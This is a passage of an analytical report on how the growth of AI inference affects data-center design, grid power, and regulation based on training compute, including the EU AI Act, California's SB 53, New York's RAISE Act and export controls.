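Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so each 1,000 kilometers between a user and a data center adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The table compares this delay with the time a model takes to generate its output at 50 tokens a second. The reasoning answer and agent session are the same lengths as in the earlier comparison of three tasks. The agent's tools run on the user's computer, so each of its 30 calls needs a round trip.

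| Task | Writing time | Delay at 100 km | Delay at 5,000 km | Delay at 5,000 km, relative to writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, 10 tokens | 0.2 seconds | 1 ms | 50 ms | 25% |
| Chat answer, 400 tokens | 8 seconds | 1 ms | 50 ms | 0.6% |
| Reasoning answer, 3,200 tokens | 64 seconds | 1 ms | 50 ms | 0.1% |
| Agent session, 9,000 tokens | 180 seconds | 30 ms | 1.5 seconds | 0.8% |

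Real cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, but even tripling these delays would make little difference to reasoning models and agents. Distance matters for code completion and spoken conversation, where people expect a response in a fraction of a second. Robots and self-driving cars often can't depend on a network.

The growth of reasoning and agents therefore weakens the case for building near cities. Yicai notes, however, that financial firms and governments often require their data to stay local, while jobs that aren't urgent can run wherever electricity is cheap.

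### Power swings in training

Synchronized training makes a data center's power demand rise and fall every few seconds. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while it computes, but little more than its idle power while the chips combine their results. An H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the demand of 100,000 chips working in step swings by 67 megawatts. Each chip draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle, and losses in the power supply raise the difference to 667 watts at the grid. Checkpoints cause longer dips, in which power falls steeply and shoots back up tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

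Power plants can't follow such changes. Nvidia says that generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

The timing of the swings can be as dangerous as their size. Electricity grids have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in a large training job's power fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines resonate below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring power plants can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. They also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but by their figures the shafts resonate at 7 cycles per second or more, so only the weaker, faster components of the swings could make them resonate.

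In January 2019, an unstable power plant in Florida caused power swings of about 200 megawatts on the grid. The swings caused no serious disruption, but they stopped only when the plant went offline. A single training job would need about 300,000 H100s to cause swings that large, and Choukse and colleagues expect the largest jobs to go well beyond 200 megawatts.

They tested three ways to smooth the load:

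- Software can give the chips pointless calculations whenever their activity drops. This slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes electricity and takes up ordinary processors for monitoring.
- Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their own power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, training used 10.5% more energy. For a job that averages 100 megawatts, that is about 92 gigawatt-hours a year.
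- Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy but costs more and takes up space.

The GB200's power floor can't satisfy the strictest utilities, because the chip's power can still vary between 90% and 110% of its rating. A 100-megawatt job could swing by 20 megawatts where a utility might allow 10. Sources also disagree on how long the feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years and favors software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses on a region-wide cluster. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with controls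 on the chips.

Uptime Institute says that inference doesn't create the large, rapid power swings that training does. But IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* attributes such swings to both training and the use of models, with server load changing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Both can be right, because Uptime describes whole facilities and IEA describes servers. A single server's load changes as requests arrive and finish, but the changes on different servers mostly cancel out. If 10,000 servers vary independently, their total varies by only a hundredth as much, in percentage terms, as one server does. The changes don't cancel out in pretraining, because the servers vary in step.

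A planner also has to decide how much power to reserve for each server. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that servers with eight H100s averaged at most 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts, even in demanding training work. Reserving the full rating would provide about a third more power than the average load needs. Some of that extra power is needed for short peaks, unless batteries can cover them or power limits on the chips can prevent them.

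### Daily demand and flexible power

Inference demand rises and falls over the day with user activity. A site built only for DeepSeek's service would have left 18% of its capacity unused on the day the company reported, but DeepSeek gives its spare chips to research at night. This makes better use of the hardware but keeps power demand high at night, so the load on the grid from a site that runs both inference and research falls less than its user traffic does.

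Deloitte argues that post-training and long reasoning are easier to interrupt than pretraining, so a shift toward them could help data centers cut their power use at times of peak demand. This is convincing for post-training rollouts and overnight document processing, but less so when a customer is waiting for an answer. Deloitte also underrates the flexibility of pretraining, which can slow down or pause at a checkpoint without any customer noticing. Live requests are easier to move than to delay, because any other site with a copy of the model and spare chips can answer them, while a pretraining run can't easily be moved.

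Electricity prices alone give operators little reason to cut back on power use. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses one kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour. Switching it off for an hour would save 10 cents but lose $2 in rent. Electricity would have to cost 20 times as much, or $2,000 per megawatt-hour, before switching the chip off made sense.

A faster grid connection is a much better incentive. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer quicker connections to data centers that agree to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. If an hour of a chip's time is worth $2, getting the chip running a year earlier is worth about $17,500, while switching it off for 100 hours a year costs $200 a year.

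Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a trial by Emerald AI, Nvidia, the grid operator National Grid and others at a UK AI data center owned by the cloud company Nebius. The site adjusted its power use at times of peak demand while protecting high-priority work. That supports the idea that operators can cut some work without disturbing the rest, although Nvidia has an interest in presenting its customers as responsible users of the grid. The result also depends on how much low-priority work a site has, and a site that only answers live requests might have very little to cut.

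In an example from Nvidia, British viewers switched on their kettles at half-time in a 2021 football match between England and Germany, raising electricity demand by about 1 gigawatt. Data centers that cut their power use by 25% would together have to be using 4 gigawatts beforehand to offset that increase.

### What the grid can deliver

The IEA projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This is slightly above the 950 terawatt-hours forecast in its earlier report, which put 2025 consumption at 485. O'Sullivan reports that the new outlook expects 120 gigawatts of new data-center capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI servers.

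These figures imply that the new capacity will be far from fully used. Running at full power all year, 120 gigawatts would consume about 1,050 terawatt-hours, twice the projected increase. One reason for the gap is probably that owners fill data centers with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Servers that draw less than their rated power would add to it. This makes it hard for grid operators to tell how much of a requested connection a site will ever use.

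Delivering power is a bigger problem than total supply. In several major markets, the announced data centers would need more power than the local system's current peak demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, likewise describes grids, not AI chips, as the bottleneck. *EasyRider* reports that some projects have failed to win approval because power swings from training could destabilize the grid.

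Some US developers are building their own gas-fired plants to avoid the wait. The IEA estimates that powering a data center reliably this way takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the center's demand, partly because that demand varies. For a 500-megawatt site, that means 650 to 850 megawatts of generators. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, along with 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries in data centers.

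Inference demand can be easier to supply with power because an operator can divide it among sites that each have less power available. Five 100-megawatt sites can serve about as many users as one 500-megawatt site, but they would be a poor substitute for it in a large pretraining run unless very fast links connected them.

### Chips for reading prompts and writing answers

Memory speed limits decode. In Yicai's example, an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters for one token and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. These figures are consistent with one byte per parameter and the chip's peak 8-bit speed. A single user could therefore get at most 48 tokens a second, even if the chip could do arithmetic faster.

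Some companies have responded with chips that keep the parameters in very fast on-chip memory. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the same 70-billion-parameter model needs over 300 of them. Users get answers quickly, but the service is cheap only if enough people use it to keep all those chips busy. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder and part of its core team. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the technology to others.

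Other designs separate the two phases of inference, prefill and decode. Prefill needs arithmetic more than fast memory, so a prefill chip can use the cheaper memory found in gaming graphics cards. Nvidia has introduced one, and Huawei has planned separate Ascend chips for prefill and decode. A rack for one prefill product needs 370 kilowatts, according to Deloitte, almost three times as much as the same supplier's training rack, so a hall designed for the training racks couldn't power or cool a full row of the prefill racks.

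Specialized chips are also harder to reassign when usage changes. Without caching, DeepSeek's traffic would have needed about 218 nodes for prefill instead of 95. If an operator had bought specialized prefill chips for all 218 nodes before caching improved, more than half would then have sat idle, while general-purpose chips could have switched to decode.

Agents may increase the number of ordinary processors (CPUs) a data center needs, because they run code, search files and query databases between calls to the model. Intel claims that data centers use about one CPU for every eight GPUs in training and one for every four in inference, and that agents could bring the ratio close to one to one. At those ratios, 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,250 CPUs for training, 2,500 for inference and close to 10,000 for agents.

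Intel sells CPUs, and the ratio it gives for training is doubtful. The servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied during training already had two CPUs for eight GPUs, which is the ratio Intel gives for inference. A shift toward more CPUs per GPU is still plausible, since an agent that spends minutes running tests uses a CPU for all of that time. But those CPUs don't have to be beside the GPUs, because an agent can run its tools on the user's computer or in another data center with little added delay (see the table of delays).

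### Large campuses or small sites

Deloitte predicts that most AI computation in 2026 will still run on powerful general-purpose AI chips, although many people expected the growth of inference to move AI onto cheaper chips and out of the largest data centers. It values these general-purpose chips at $200 billion or more, compared with about $50 billion for chips designed for inference. It expects most of the general-purpose chips to be in large data centers and others to be in servers that companies keep on their own premises, a market it puts at over $50 billion.

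Deloitte's main reason is the amount of compute that newer techniques use. It puts post-training at 30 times the compute of the original training run, and long reasoning at over 100 times that of a simple request. Both numbers come from a post by Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The first is for post-training "in aggregate", which presumably includes the versions that different companies make from one model, so it isn't an estimate of a single lab's training.

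Batching is a stronger argument against very small sites. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack at its theoretical peak, reading the parameters takes the same time for ten simultaneous users as for 870, so with ten, each user's share of that time is 87 times as large. A phone or laptop has one user, which is one reason it can handle only small models. Deloitte thinks the AI chips in these devices are powerful enough for tasks like summarizing an email, but not for long reasoning.

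This argument still allows for sites of moderate size. A 5-megawatt building could hold nearly 40 racks like Nvidia's training racks, and tens of thousands of simultaneous users could keep them busy if most of those users wanted the same few models. McKinsey expects inference to drive construction of sites in and near cities, chosen for quick responses and good network connections, while training stays on large campuses. Deloitte also expects some smaller inference sites near cities, so the two firms disagree mainly about how much inference will happen there.

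Construction so far favors large sites. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for advanced data centers built specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months. Its November outlook counts 93 large ones under construction with a combined demand of about 50 gigawatts, an average of 540 megawatts each.

Training alone probably won't fill those 93 projects. McKinsey forecasts that training's power demand will grow by 39 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, and inference's by 72. If all of training's growth went into the projects, 11 gigawatts would be left for inference. If the projects ran only inference, at least 22 gigawatts of inference's growth would have to go elsewhere, either to smaller sites or to large ones that builders haven't started yet. This calculation is rough because it combines two organizations' figures, but it suggests that training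 is unlikely to go entirely to large campuses and inference entirely to small sites.

China Mobile built a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese-made chips for inference in Qingyang, in the inland province of Gansu, which is a counterexample to the idea that inference belongs near big cities. China Mobile says that better software raised the cluster's utilization from 67% to over 90%. These figures must refer to the share of chips in use, not the share of their peak speed.

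Specialized chips don't necessarily lead to small sites either. Google designed its Ironwood TPU mainly for inference, as Microsoft did its Maia 200, which Microsoft says delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. Large cloud companies can justify designing such chips because they have enough steady traffic of their own to spread the cost. If these chips succeed, most inference could still run at large sites, as Deloitte predicts, even if Deloitte is wrong about which chips will run it.

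Owners have good reason to want buildings that can handle both training and inference. A site with a fast network across all its chips can switch from training to serving, but one built as separate serving units can't take on a large pretraining run, though it could still generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A site that suits many kinds of work is also easier to rent to a competitor, as Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1 from xAI shows.

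A data center built for both training and inference needs the network and power smoothing that training requires, as well as the backup power and outside connections that a live service requires. If this raised the cost by 10%, it would pay for itself by keeping about 9% of the site's capacity from standing idle. The extra cost is harder to justify for a company that never pretrains large models, because it would be paying for a network it doesn't need.

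## What the shift means for rules based on training compute

Some AI laws place extra duties on a developer once training a model has used more than a set amount of compute. These compute thresholds work best when more training is the main way to make a model more capable. Developers and users can now also get better results by running a finished model for longer. Training includes more inference than it used to, which makes training compute harder to count.

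### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, because it has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips in advance, but it can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention another advantage of training compute, which is that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number.

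Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. At 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 47,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Few companies can afford such a run, so a threshold at that level exempts almost everyone else.

Capability has also risen roughly in line with training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler relied on that link in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends thresholds as a first filter. As Kumar and Manning summarize the argument in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), regulators can use a threshold to pick out, with little effort, the models that might be risky, and then look at those more closely. On this view a threshold has to catch most of the dangerous models but doesn't have to measure risk accurately.

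### The thresholds in late 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule seems to cover it | Counts | Counts |
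| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

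California's threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid it by training with integers (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so it presumably counts too. It is less clear whether a developer must count the compute that produced synthetic data for pretraining.

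The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same counting rule. Governor Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to the National Law Review. The final definitions leave this out, so a small model that learned most of its skills from a very large one can fall below the threshold.

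The laws also differ on companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold would apply to Cognition, which built SWE-2 on Kimi K3. California's definition of a frontier developer seems stricter about who did the training, since the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

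### What the European count includes

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Besides pretraining and fine-tuning, this includes:

- generating synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away (if it generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count)
- the training behind any existing parameters that the developer starts from or merges into the model

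A developer may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score rollouts

In practice, experiments are the largest category of compute excluded from a model's count. Final training runs use a small part of a lab's research compute, so most of that compute is probably never counted toward any model.

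The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but the general rule should cover them, because rollouts contribute to a model's capabilities and are a kind of private synthetic data. This should include rollouts the developer discards. For models without systemic risk, however, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which seems to exclude rollouts. This narrower definition applies to the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

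### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the European count

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much internal inference can matter. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% below the EU threshold. Suppose that DeepSeek then generated 3 trillion tokens of rollouts and private synthetic data with the same model, and trained on the best quarter of them. These amounts are invented, but the calculation follows the Commission's rules:

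| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens | 9.70 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on 0.75 trillion generated tokens | 0.22 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total without internal inference** | **9.92 × 10²⁴** |
| Generating 3 trillion tokens | 0.29 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total with internal inference** | **1.02 × 10²⁵** |

Internal inference adds only 3% here, but that puts the model over the threshold. The change would matter to DeepSeek because open-weight models with systemic risk lose the exemptions that other open models can get.

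The effect is much larger when a developer does a lot of reinforcement learning. If training on rollouts takes as much compute as pretraining, and the developer keeps one rollout in four, generating all the rollouts takes a third more compute than pretraining. A model pretrained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without internal inference and 1.3 × 10²⁵ with it.

DeepSeek actually distilled specialist models into V4, which could keep much of this compute out of the count. The guidelines exclude the training of parent models, so the specialists' reinforcement learning might not count toward V4-Pro's total, even though it contributed to the model's capabilities. The specialists' forward passes during distillation presumably still count.

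Because the Commission allows a 30% error, a developer could also report 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.29 × 10²⁵. A developer could make a far bigger error by mistakenly using the guidelines' shortcut, six times parameters times tokens, for a mixture of experts such as Beam. The shortcut counts all of a model's parameters, so it would overstate the compute about 21-fold.

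### Buying capability at the time of use

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss the capability users can gain through inference. Toby Ord raised this problem in February 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. His later paper that year, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below all three thresholds, that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above them.

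That exchange rate is optimistic for a single technique. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that matching a model trained with a thousand times more compute takes about a million times more inference compute, even when answers are easy to check. A developer might do better by combining techniques, but the gains are uncertain.

Smaller differences in training compute are easier to make up with more inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison on GPQA Diamond, using about 14 times as many tokens at inference made up for a tenfold difference in training compute. A model well below the EU threshold can therefore match one at the threshold on this test, at a price many users could pay.

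Very large increases in inference compute are affordable for a few important tasks. A chat answer from a model like Kimi K2.6 takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much compute would occupy an H100 for about 1.7 hours at 10% utilization and cost about $3.40. Giving 100 million people one such answer a day would take about 7 million H100s, four times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The danger that thresholds miss is therefore more likely to come from someone who needs a few very good answers, such as help with a biological weapon, than from a mass-market product.

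Highly capable models can also fall below a threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models reportedly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they would not count as frontier models under California's law, although some were among the most capable available. The law would still cover Anthropic as a developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

### Whether a first filter still works

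Ord doesn't conclude that lawmakers should abandon thresholds. Extra inference also helps models trained with more compute, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. Extra inference also stops helping at some point, and raising that limit takes substantial research. But the limit is rising. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as the smaller o1-mini.

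The filter argument is a good reply to the claim that training compute no longer matters, but a weaker defense of any particular threshold. False alarms are tolerable because regulators can examine a harmless model and release it from the extra duties. Missed models are a bigger problem because nobody may examine them. EU regulators can still designate models that fall below the threshold. California's definition of a frontier model includes no equivalent power, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may need further legislation.

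### Proposed repairs

Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the models that can close the gap, but it would also cover far more models overall. By Kumar and Manning's count, 19 notable models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023, compared with four that had passed 10²⁵. Many newer open models can reason at length, so the inference condition would exclude few of them.

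Capability tests address the problem more directly, as long as evaluators give models a realistic inference budget. An answer that uses 10,000 times the normal compute costs $3.40, so a test of 1,000 questions costs only $3,400. Agent tasks are more expensive. The coding session described earlier used 116 times as much compute as a chat answer, so 1,000 such tasks, each run at 10,000 times its normal compute, would cost about $390,000. That is still little for a frontier lab, but a lot for a university or a small company. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

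Tests can't completely replace thresholds, because regulators still need a way to decide which models to test. An evaluator may also miss a better way of using inference that someone discovers after release.

Another approach is to regulate developers instead of individual models. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue. Unlike training compute, revenue rises as a developer sells more inference, so a revenue threshold also captures growth in use.

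But in both states a developer must cross the compute threshold before its revenue matters. The revenue test reduces the number of companies with the heaviest duties and can't bring in a company whose models all used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule based only on the developer's size would cover large companies below the compute threshold, but it could miss a well-funded lab that has no products yet.

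Regulators could also require developers to report large deployments. DeepSeek's service used about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a day in early 2025, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ a year at that rate. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of inference a year would have covered it, although V3's training compute was below the EU's threshold. Such a rule would help regulators find models with many users or many running agents, but not a person who spends a few dollars on one dangerous question.

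Rules need to address internal deployments separately. Ord points out that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a lab could use a much better model internally without outsiders knowing. California requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

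Internal use could matter most if labs succeed with what Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. A model uses a lot of inference to produce better answers, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the lab repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, and within 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work for language models.

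The EU count would depend on how a lab carried out the process. If the lab kept training the same parameters, the compute from all the earlier rounds would count. If it trained a fresh model each time, it could exclude the compute used to train the earlier models, because those would be parent models.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Fixed thresholds cover more models as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of covered models through 2028. They first projected total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They then assigned part of it to training released models and divided that part among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

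The main forecast adapts Dean's split and assumes that training uses 40% of compute in 2025 and 2026, then 30%. An alternative forecast uses the *GATE* projection, in which training uses 90% in 2025 and 70% afterward.

| Models by the end of 2028 | Main forecast | With *GATE*'s training share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 (103–306) | 221 (132–380) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 (45–148) | 105 (59–183) |

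The ranges are 90% intervals. The paper repeats the alternative's figures under a different scenario, apparently by mistake, but they fit the *GATE* scenario better.

Roughly doubling training's share of compute raises the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by only 34%. Even that overstates the effect on future releases, because the scenario with the larger share starts with 46 such models at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had counted 24. Among models released from 2025 through 2028, the difference is 23%.

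The split between training and inference has little effect on the forecast because total compute grows so fast. At 4.1-fold growth a year, halving training's share delays reaching a given amount of training compute by only about six months. A shift toward inference would therefore slow the growth in the number of regulated models but not stop it.

Kumar and Manning's forecast also doesn't match the legal definition, because it lists synthetic data generation separately from training, while the EU counts it as training compute if the data is private. As internal inference grows, more models could cross the threshold than they predict. But their median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 may be too high if other labs' models are like Anthropic's.

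Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every new model with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep regulators' work manageable, but a model could fall out of scope because a competitor trained a larger one, even though its own risks hadn't changed.

### Export controls

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the growth of inference changes what those restrictions can achieve. Decode speed depends mainly on memory speed, so a chip with fast memory can generate answers quickly even if it does arithmetic slowly. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 spends 300 times as long reading the parameters for one token as doing the arithmetic. A chip with the same memory but a tenth of the arithmetic speed would still spend 30 times as long reading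 as doing arithmetic, so a single user wouldn't notice the difference.

With batching, the weaker chip would keep up with the H100 until about 30 people were using it at once. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed would hold it back, while the H100 wouldn't reach that point until about 300 users. The weaker chip would also be ten times slower at reading prompts (prefill). Limits on arithmetic speed therefore restrict pretraining and the reading of long prompts more than decode, which would be restricted more by limits on memory speed.

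Chinese companies already have chips suitable for inference, such as Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend, and inference doesn't require one enormous cluster. Ord expects that export controls, data center monitoring and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers will become less effective, because more companies can supply compute for inference than for large training runs.

The number of chips could still matter more than before. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord calculates that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference to reach the same performance, those chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

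At DeepSeek's rate of about 5,000 tokens per chip per second, 100,000 chips could run about 53 million coding sessions a day like the one in the earlier example. If each session needed 100 times as many tokens, they could run only 530,000. A country with few chips could then have a model as good as its rival's but run far fewer agents. Export controls that limit the total supply of chips would still restrict how many agents the country could run, even if they couldn't prevent it from getting a capable model.

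The same reasoning applies to stolen or openly released models. Ord argues that their parameters become somewhat less valuable when running the models is the main expense, because a thief still has to pay for the chips. That expense is small for someone who needs only a few answers, so it gives little protection against them.

### Telling training from serving

Companies or countries might agree to limit training while allowing models already in use to keep running. Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference. They could recognize ordinary pretraining fairly easily by its power swings, but batteries that smooth the load for the grid would hide those swings from anyone measuring power outside the building.

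Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize, because generating rollouts is the same kind of computation as answering users. The servers that generate rollouts don't have to be at the training site. One step of INTELLECT-3's training produced at most 268 million tokens, or about 1 gigabyte at four bytes per token, so a company could generate rollouts at a site it claimed was serving customers and send them elsewhere for training.

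Frequent parameter updates are a better clue that a server is being used for training. Each INTELLECT-3 server received about 212 gigabytes of new parameters roughly every 25 minutes, while a server answering customers can use the same parameters for months. Inspectors could look for these updates if they had access to the servers or the internal network. But a company could update less often and accept slower learning, or generate a large batch of synthetic data with an unchanged model.

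Sometimes even the company running the chips can't tell what the work is for. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax collected Claude's answers for training. If it did, an inspector at Anthropic's data center would have seen only inference.

Larger inference fleets also make a training run easier to hide. At 25% utilization, 5% of a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, four times the EU threshold. Just 1% of a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of such a fleet's work to rule out a run of that size, assuming the remaining chips had the fast connections that pretraining needs.

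A limit on a company's total number of chips would be much easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what each chip was doing. But it would restrict serving as well as training, and a company could still move chips from serving customers to research without breaking the limit.
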